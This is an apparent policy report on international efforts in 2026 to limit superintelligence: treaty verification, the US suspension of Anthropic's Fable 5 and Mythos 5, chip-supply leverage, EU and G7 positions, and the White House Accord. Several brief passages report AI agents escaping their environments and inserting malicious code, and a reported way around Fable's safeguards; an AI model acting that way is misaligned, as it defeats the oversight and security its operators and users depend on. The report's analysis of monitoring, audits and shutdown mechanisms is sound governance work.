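Inspectors could visit data centres now, and governments could protect whistleblowers, use satellites to look for the largest sites, and require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as secure meters and mathematical proof of what a developer trained, are the least developed. Baker and colleagues think all six layers of verification could eventually work, but expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

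Estimates of how long that will take depend on how much certainty governments want. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a government that prioritized verification could have basic versions of many methods in months and stronger ones in a few years. Martin and Kelly are also fairly optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), arguing that independent auditors can check limits on frontier development.

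That makes an early agreement possible but expensive, because inspectors would have to stay at the largest data centres and shut down whatever they couldn't check until better technology allowed a lighter regime. Research on verification is therefore worth funding before anyone agrees on a limit, and G7 governments could fund it without committing to one.

### Intrusive powers and permanent leaders

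Critics of a ban worry about the power it would give governments. Officials would know where every large group of chips was, read companies' code and track scientists' jobs. If chips had a remote off-switch, whoever controlled it could threaten another country's economy. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The drafters also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts sensitive exports. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards, including checks that don't reveal companies' secrets and a requirement that several parties approve any decision to disable chips.

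The reply is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon, but someone who doubts it will see a definite loss of privacy in return for protection from a danger that may never come. The exemption for small clusters limits the intrusion by leaving ordinary people alone. But the exemption can last only if efficiency improves more slowly, so Scher and colleagues would rather monitor a few thousand researchers than everyone's computers.

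The other complaint is that a ban would make the lead of today's top AI companies permanent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could continue to sell their existing models, while Mistral would break the law by training one as large. The drafters' limit on further training would stop the leaders from improving their old models very much, and the drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Countries that joined could also keep buying and using AI chips, which the treaty would deny to countries that stayed out.

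Those terms would stop the front-runners from moving further ahead but wouldn't help anyone catch up. France, Germany or Japan could reasonably demand guaranteed access to existing American models before signing. The trusted partners scheme that leaders discussed at Evian would be an obvious starting point, if the access lasted as long as the ban and Washington couldn't withdraw it in a trade dispute.

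## Who could enforce a limit: models, chips and market access

### The June 2026 suspension

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to a frontier model in a single afternoon. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order rested on export control powers and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to selected organisations. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

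The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said that this had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

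The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It is an important precedent for a limit on superintelligence because the president's officials took a model off the market worldwide within hours and without a new law. But the order controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic remained free to train a more capable one. Barring foreign employees would slow, but not stop, any company that recruits researchers from around the world.

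The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again. Customers could use Fable again on 1 July. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly what Anthropic had changed, and that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request.

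### The trusted partners scheme

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the suspension, which came three days before the Evian summit, left some foreign governments doubting that they could depend on the United States. On his way to the summit, Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told reporters that the potential of the new technology should be available to all countries, according to The National. The allies objected to losing the models and were asking for more access, not for a limit.

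Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported that delegates at the summit's opening dinner had suggested, mainly to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. These could be countries or companies. If a country were a partner, its government could plan on having access, but if Washington approved companies one by one, it could admit a French bank and refuse the French cybersecurity agency. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

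After the summit, the phrase "trusted partner" came to describe an American list of companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that the trusted partner programme gave companies advanced models before public release, under rules that were unclear to people outside the administration. In mid-October the administration had still not published its wider framework for new models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), this left it unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

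In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It dropped the request about two weeks later, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). By early December the G7 governments had published no terms for a joint scheme, and access still depended on decisions that Washington could reverse.

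The US government handles chips in a similar way. In November it agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced semiconductors (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The same month it issued a rule to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting American chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). If a US government ever wanted a limit on superintelligence, it could make other countries join by selling chips and models only to those that did.

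### What the Netherlands, Germany and Japan can withhold

The other G7 members and the EU control several steps in making the chips. Manufacturers print the circuits of an advanced AI chip onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can do this. Two German companies supply key parts: Trumpf makes the laser used to produce the light, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus it. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings, called photoresists, and much of the equipment used alongside the machines. The shares below are industry estimates from the mid-2020s.

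| Product | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | When a cut-off would reduce chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | After a year or more |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | After a year or more |
| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | About 90% | Within months |
| Machines that apply photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% | After a year or more |
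| Insulating film for processor packages | Ajinomoto (Japan) | More than 95% | Within months |

Withholding new chipmaking machines would take the longest to have an effect, because factories can keep using the ones they have. Photoresist spoils within months, so factories can't stockpile much of it, and ASML's machines need regular spare parts and servicing. A coalition that wanted quick results would therefore withhold materials and maintenance. In 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Chipmakers would find it much harder to replace the most advanced photoresists if every Japanese company stopped supplying them at once.

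Even a complete cut-off of chip supplies would leave AI companies with the chips they already own, and they will be able to do more with those chips each year as training methods improve. A cut-off would slow the leading companies considerably, but it would not stop one that was already close to superintelligence. It would also hurt other buyers of advanced chips, because the same factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the processors for phones and ordinary servers.

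### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

The Netherlands and Japan have already used this leverage against China. In 2019, after US lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. In January 2023, both governments reached an understanding with the United States to tighten export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for the best of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, and it widened the controls in 2024.

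The controls have held China back, but less than their designers hoped. Chinese companies bought older machines while they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. That year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used such machines to make a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The controls have probably delayed China by several years, which would be valuable during a pause on superintelligence, but they have also given China a strong reason to do without Dutch machines.

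Neither government has used these controls against the wishes of the United States, and doing so would be harder. ASML builds part of its light source in San Diego, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign products that contain American technology. Washington could retaliate by cutting ASML off from its American-made components. That would also damage American chip supplies, so both sides would have reason to avoid it.

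The EU could also restrict access to its market of about 450 million people, though this is more effective at changing what companies sell than what they train. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this kind of pressure works best when it attracts little attention, because officials can then settle technical rules and companies can adapt before politicians object. AI is now far too prominent for that, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that burden its companies.

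### A coalition without the United States

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or industry that can't match the United States or China. In late 2025, the AI company Conjecture and ControlAI published a paper on how these countries could prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. The two organizations believe that whoever fully automates AI research will gain a lead that nobody can close. Unless middle powers prevent superintelligence, the paper argues, they can only ally themselves with one of the superpowers and hope that it still respects their sovereignty once it has superintelligence.

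The proposed agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would accept inspections under a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft, ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If the United States did not join, an American company could lose its European customers while its chip supplier lost access to Dutch chipmaking machines.

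The members would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would begin with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that a superpower couldn't easily retaliate against just one. In the most extreme cases, the coalition would treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

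The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada together have about 27% of the world's GDP but only about 8% of its population. Adding India alone would take them past the population threshold. Without India or China, they could just reach it by recruiting Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Those countries supply few of the things that AI companies need, so the coalition's leverage would still come from a few members, chiefly the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Taiwan and South Korea, which have the most important chip factories, would add much more leverage, but both rely on the United States for their security.

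Each new member is supposed to strengthen the incentive to join, until one superpower joins to avoid isolation and leaves the other alone. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted starts with both superpowers as members. If a coalition started without them, its early members would have to bear the burdens of membership for years before it was large enough to put pressure on outsiders.

### Could the coalition withstand American pressure?

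Europe depends on the United States for much more than chatbots. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, so a sudden loss of service would disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices. Most European members of the coalition also rely on NATO, and Japan relies on its own alliance with the United States. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing intelligence with wartime Ukraine for about a week during a political dispute. A government that saw this would think carefully before embargoing the United States.

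Tariffs have already made allies retreat over smaller issues. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump ended trade talks over it. The next month the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. Firmness sometimes works, though. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days, after European governments discussed countermeasures and NATO's secretary general talked to him. But those governments were defending an ally's territory, which is easier to explain to voters than an embargo over an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

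If China continued to develop AI, the coalition would need to isolate it too, and China also retaliates. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks.

Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks it shows the plan can't work. Members would have to commit everything with no way to back down, and any of them could gain a lot by defecting. The United States could offer the Netherlands guaranteed models, chips and protection in return for resuming ASML's deliveries. If the Netherlands accepted, the embargo would lose its most important part. Leicht says using the chip supply chain in this way would be "economically suicidal",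 although he can imagine countries doing it if AI had already hurt them badly enough.

Timing is an even bigger problem. A government that expects superintelligence within two or three years, and lasting supremacy from it, may accept a severe recession to get there first. The trade measures would take about that long to have their full effect. The paper proposes starting early and keeping the option of force. But the UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and few lawyers would count a training run as one. A European threat to bomb an American data centre would not be credible, and if it were, it could start a nuclear war.

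Middle powers are therefore very unlikely to stop an American developer that its own government supports. They could still make it harder for the United States to refuse to negotiate, especially if a serious accident had divided American opinion. They could do this by agreeing which exports they would restrict and after what event, without imposing an embargo. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to keep industries that complement AI, such as semiconductors, and not to build their own frontier models. Countries that followed this advice would have something to bargain with and would not add another competitor to the race.

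### Access in exchange for common safeguards

So far most allied governments have moved towards the opposite strategy. The purest form of this strategy, which Chatham House describes as one option for middle powers, is to commit fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The EU and several European governments signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, in late June, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Brookings counts 24 participating governments. In August the US State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

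In a fuller bargain, the allies would adopt common safety tests and help keep advanced chips and models from China, and in return the United States would guarantee the allies' access. Amodei and Hassabis proposed a similar coalition at Evian. Diplomatic sources quoted by The National likewise described the trusted partners scheme as a way for America and Europe to exchange innovations and stop China from catching up.

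A serious safety argument supports this strategy. American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first, and an arrangement that includes their government can apply to them directly, while an embargo can only make their work more expensive. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all withhold chips and machines, China will find it much harder to keep up. With a large and secure lead, American developers could spend a year on safety and still be ahead. Allied evaluators would also see new models early, as British evaluators have, and could warn of dangers that a company had missed or ignored.

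The argument depends on the United States using its lead to slow down. Nothing in the bargain obliges it to, and a company that is ahead usually wants to stay ahead. Allies who had given up their leverage in return for access would find it hard to object. After the events of June, they also have little reason to trust a guarantee of access unless it came in a binding agreement with a penalty for withdrawal. The EU has set one condition for its technology talks with Washington. One of its representatives told Axios that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

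Excluding China also makes a worldwide limit harder to reach. Such a limit would work only if China accepted inspections, and it is unlikely to accept them from a group whose declared purpose is to keep it behind. Bitter sees China's absence as the main weakness in the G7's claim to speak for the world on AI. The allies could reduce this problem by letting China buy chips again once it accepted the same limits and inspections as everyone else.

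### Do the sovereignty programmes help?

The EU and Canada also want to depend less on American AI. In June the Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, which includes AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) and proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. That month Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Canada's leading AI developer, Cohere, had bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha earlier in the year and wanted to extend its partnerships to all G7 countries, according to the Associated Press.

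None of this will make Europe or Canada equal to the United States soon. Brookings cites an estimate that American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and expects five US technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure and other capital in 2026. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion over several years, much of it from private investors. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to American investment.

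Sovereignty programmes can make it easier for European governments to support a limit by reducing their vulnerability to American threats. If European hospitals and ministries could run on European servers with adequate European models, a government could support strict rules without fearing that Washington would switch its services off. This doesn't require a frontier model, because most public services need reliability more than the greatest capability.

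But the programmes also give companies and officials a reason to oppose a limit. Mistral and Cohere would lose if a treaty froze the present ranking of developers, and their governments would probably take their side, having supported them with public money. The political mood around the programmes also favours speed. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

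Any limit would have to cover the computing centres themselves. The Commission has planned for gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so one could exceed MIRI's proposed training cap within hours. They would be easy to inspect, because governments are helping to pay for them and know where they are. The EU could make inspection a condition of the funding and use the sites to test verification methods before asking other countries to accept those methods.

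Over the next two or three years, the programmes will probably make a limit somewhat harder to agree, because the new companies are already lobbying, while the independence governments need to resist US pressure will take much longer to build. The balance would improve if the EU and Canada spent the money on secure computing, public services and the chip industries they already lead, instead of competing to build the most capable model.

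## The EU's position and the call by 21 countries in September 2026

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing the most advanced AI models, even though the EU was trying to build up its own AI industry. Five days later, she joined the leaders of 20 countries in calling for tighter control of frontier models.

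### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and warned that models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". But she based her case for slowing down mainly on what AI executives had said. She told the Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", by which she presumably meant recursive self-improvement. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as Soares and Jahangir reported.

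The executives' warnings deserve some weight, because they know their systems better than any outsider and a slowdown would cost them money. But a company that is ahead might also welcome a slowdown that keeps it ahead. The people developing the technology weren't unanimous either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued the day before that competition already gives companies an incentive to build safely.

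The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the speech, lists two measures on frontier models. The Commission would bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It would also keep working with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners. The summary gives no date or budget for either measure, while the Commission's plans for industrial AI in sectors such as health, transport and manufacturing were due in November.

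According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), the phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. Amodei urged competing laboratories to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day.

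The Commission can offer concrete help on antitrust. EU competition law prohibits companies from agreeing to limit production or technical development, and a pact between laboratories to delay their next models could easily break that rule. The Commission enforces the law and can decide, in the public interest, that the prohibition doesn't apply to a particular agreement. In return for such a decision, it could insist that independent evaluators check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

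Von der Leyen didn't say when the meeting with the laboratories would be or which companies she would invite, and by early December there was no public sign that it had happened. The Commission's best-known dealings with the laboratories that autumn were its formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as a test of the AI Act. The closest equivalent to the meeting she had announced was one that President Macron hosted on 9 November for the Paris Call, which Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video.

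### The slogan and its critics

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Under that wording, the AI companies would set the pace and the EU would support them, even though the Commission can already investigate and fine the companies.

Von der Leyen had relied on AI executives before. In May 2025 she said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. When outsiders asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed partly to statements by the heads of AI companies. A group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim. The forecast has held up better than those scientists expected. Executives with a commercial interest in a prediction can still be right, but a regulator needs its own evidence to check what they say.

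Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", a reference to the Digital Omnibus. His criticism is fair for high-risk uses such as hiring, where the EU postponed its rules, but weaker for frontier models, where it kept them.

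Von der Leyen countered that the AI Act is "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place", and the Commission maintained that month that regulators had the powers they needed. This is a stronger reply to the charge of deregulation than to Crider, because the Act contains no power to set the speed of development. The Commission's list of new initiatives doesn't include a law that would create that power, so for now the EU can slow a developer's training only if the developer cooperates.

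### How the September call came about

Norway and Finland initiated the joint statement of 21 September. The week before, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the leaders of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The comparison is a good one, but governments usually license arms manufacturers on their own territory, whereas Norway has no such control over a laboratory in San Francisco.

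The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that the Netherlands planned talks with like-minded partners during the UN General Assembly.

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people stay in control. His position was close to von der Leyen's, though the demands the leaders signed don't include the word "pace".

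### What the leaders asked for

They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
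- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders addressed it to companies. A company can require its own staff to carry out testing, but requiring competitors to do the same takes legislation. The AI Act already imposes such a duty in the EU countries that signed. Canada's last general AI bill lapsed in January 2025, so it places no testing duty on the companies its prime minister was addressing.

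The international institution matters most for a limit on superintelligence. If a model reached an agreed level of ability, governments would have to meet and could then decide on a halt, but they would not have to decide anything. The leaders did not set the thresholds or say who would measure a model's abilities. Measurement would depend on access to laboratories in the United States and China, neither of which signed.

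Three days later, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. An obvious next step would be to choose one threshold and name the laboratories that should report when they reach it. The signatories could do that among themselves before any new institution exists.

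### Who signed

The launch list of signatories published by the President of Finland has 22 names. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and the others came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc counted 21 countries by the time the Dutch government published the text. Other leaders can still join.

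Eight of the launch signatories are EU members, with about 38% of the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, together they could block an attempt to weaken the law on frontier models. To pass a stricter law, they would need at least seven more governments, including France, Italy or Poland. Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, so her signature doesn't commit those governments.

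Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the launch list. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Italy were not on it. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a government can decline to sign a text without opposing its principle. As of 23 September, France's junior minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented on the country's decision not to join.

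France's later behaviour supports that caution. In the Paris Call, Macron and the other signatories listed the September statement among the efforts that had prepared the ground for their own. The first published lists of Paris signatories had only two G7 governments, Canada and France. A fuller list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan and the United Kingdom, as well as Sierra Leone. Putting the two texts side by side gives a better idea of where the G7 stands than either does alone:

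| Government or institution | September call (launch list) | Paris Call (Dutch list) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Not listed |
| European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
| France | Not listed | Signed |
| Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
| Italy | Not listed | Not listed |
| United States | Not listed | Not listed |

Five of the seven G7 countries have signed a text that asks for independent evaluation and names either loss of control or the need for human control. Which governments signed which text probably depended largely on who was hosting and what else each government was negotiating at the time. France, for example, had its own initiative to launch. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, so the lack of an American signature doesn't mean that the US government had stopped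 talking.

Under the Paris Call, developers also committed to put in place mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The September leaders didn't ask for this commitment. The AI Act's reach is most doubtful at those two stages. But the companies didn't agree on when they would use the mechanisms, so a company could install one and never use it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

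### The Dublin summit and the Parliament

The EU's 27 national leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said they would discuss how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

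Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, on the morning of the meeting, that competitiveness came first on the agenda. The leaders planned to discuss funding and red tape as well as guardrails. Their two outside speakers represented both sides of the subject: Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people warning about AI.

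The EU was struggling to catch up. The Commission wants seven AI gigafactories and has promised to mobilise €20 billion for them, but the plan had stalled because member states were arguing over how much to spend on competitiveness in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget. The leaders also had less time for AI than they had expected. US envoys had flown to Dublin to meet Ukraine's president, so the war in Ukraine was added to the agenda.

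Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed with Mensch and Hinton how Europe could build its industry while making sure that companies develop AI responsibly. Leaders don't normally adopt formal conclusions at such informal meetings, and there is no sign that they agreed on a limit for frontier models. If they want the Commission to propose one, they can ask for it in the conclusions of a regular summit in Brussels.

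The day before the Dublin meeting, the European Parliament had gone further by calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, though its call covers much more than superintelligence. For nearly a decade, MEPs have discussed machines that surpass humans. In February 2017 they voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics that acknowledged AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In April 2023 a dozen MEPs working on the AI Act asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a summit on very powerful AI. None of these was a vote on whether to ban superintelligence.

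Officials in Brussels kept working on the subject after Dublin. Uuk reported that the AI Office briefed the AI Act's advisory forum on 16 November about model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. He also reported that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections on 3 November. Such a deal would be more ambitious than anything the leaders are known to have settled in Dublin.

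### Pacing and catching up

Von der Leyen tried to reconcile the two goals by lowering one of them. She said in September that Europe doesn't need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, though a year earlier she had called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". If Europe mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and farming, it loses little when American laboratories slow down, because existing models already offer more than most European companies have managed to use.

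A weakness in her argument is that a Europe that only buys AI may become unable to judge whether a foreign model is dangerous. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. Hiring evaluators and giving them access to the models would be a much cheaper remedy than building a frontier laboratory, though salaries at the leading companies make evaluators hard to hire.

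France is less willing to give up on frontier AI. On 2 December, Macron's office announced a European venture for "sovereign AI research" with public and private partners (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). France has Mistral, and its plentiful nuclear electricity can attract data centres. The sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June also strengthened the French case for independence.

The Paris Call is compatible with all of this. It commits companies to evaluation and incident reporting, which Mistral can manage, but doesn't limit what anyone may build. The signatories also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral has released many of its models with open weights.

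Germany has less to lose from a limit on frontier models. In November 2023 it joined France and Italy in trying to replace the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. The Parliament resisted, and the rules stayed. Aleph Alpha has since stopped competing to build frontier models. Germany's largest companies mostly want to use AI in cars, machines and business software, and in 2025 the heads of Siemens and SAP asked the EU to revise its rules, which they said were holding such uses back. Chancellor Friedrich Merz can therefore support testing for American frontier models while asking for lighter rules on industrial AI, and German business has little reason to object to either.

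Italy's position is the hardest to interpret. The country made AI a theme of its G7 presidency in 2024 and passed a national AI law in 2025, yet it is on neither list of signatories. The Italian AI company Domyn signed the Paris Call. The Italian government may not have wanted to join texts that the United States was staying out of, but this is a guess.

Canada is the keenest of the four. Mark Carney signed both texts, and von der Leyen's speech offered Canada a path to becoming the EU's first associate member, including a technology alliance. The EU's treaties don't define associate membership, but they allow association agreements with other countries. Canada, the EU and the United Kingdom already belong to an international network of AI evaluators, which the Paris signatories want to use to make test results easier to compare. Joint evaluations through that network are probably the part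 of von der Leyen's offer that the three could deliver soonest.

A European government that is trying to catch up can support a slowdown for purely commercial reasons, because the gap would shrink if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Mistral didn't. The real test of that support would be a limit that also applied to European developers, such as the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call required Macron, Merz or von der Leyen to say whether they would accept such a limit.

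## The United States' terms and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

European leaders could call for a slowdown in 2026 without giving up much, because the developers who would have to slow down are mostly American. The US government let those developers supervise themselves and rejected global rules, although it also began talking to China. The United Kingdom hopes to bring the United States and China into one agreement in 2027, when it chairs the G20.

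### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the government's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
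- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. They apply after release and also during training, the stage where it is least certain that the AI Act applies.

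The accord included no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
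| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee review compliance |

This goes further than the Hiroshima process, which doesn't require companies to hire auditors. Meta's signature also matters, because Meta has stayed out of that process and refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But each company hires its own auditor, who will report to the company's board, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so auditors may apply tests that the audited companies wrote.

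The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices, so a broken promise might have legal consequences if the commission chose to bring a case.

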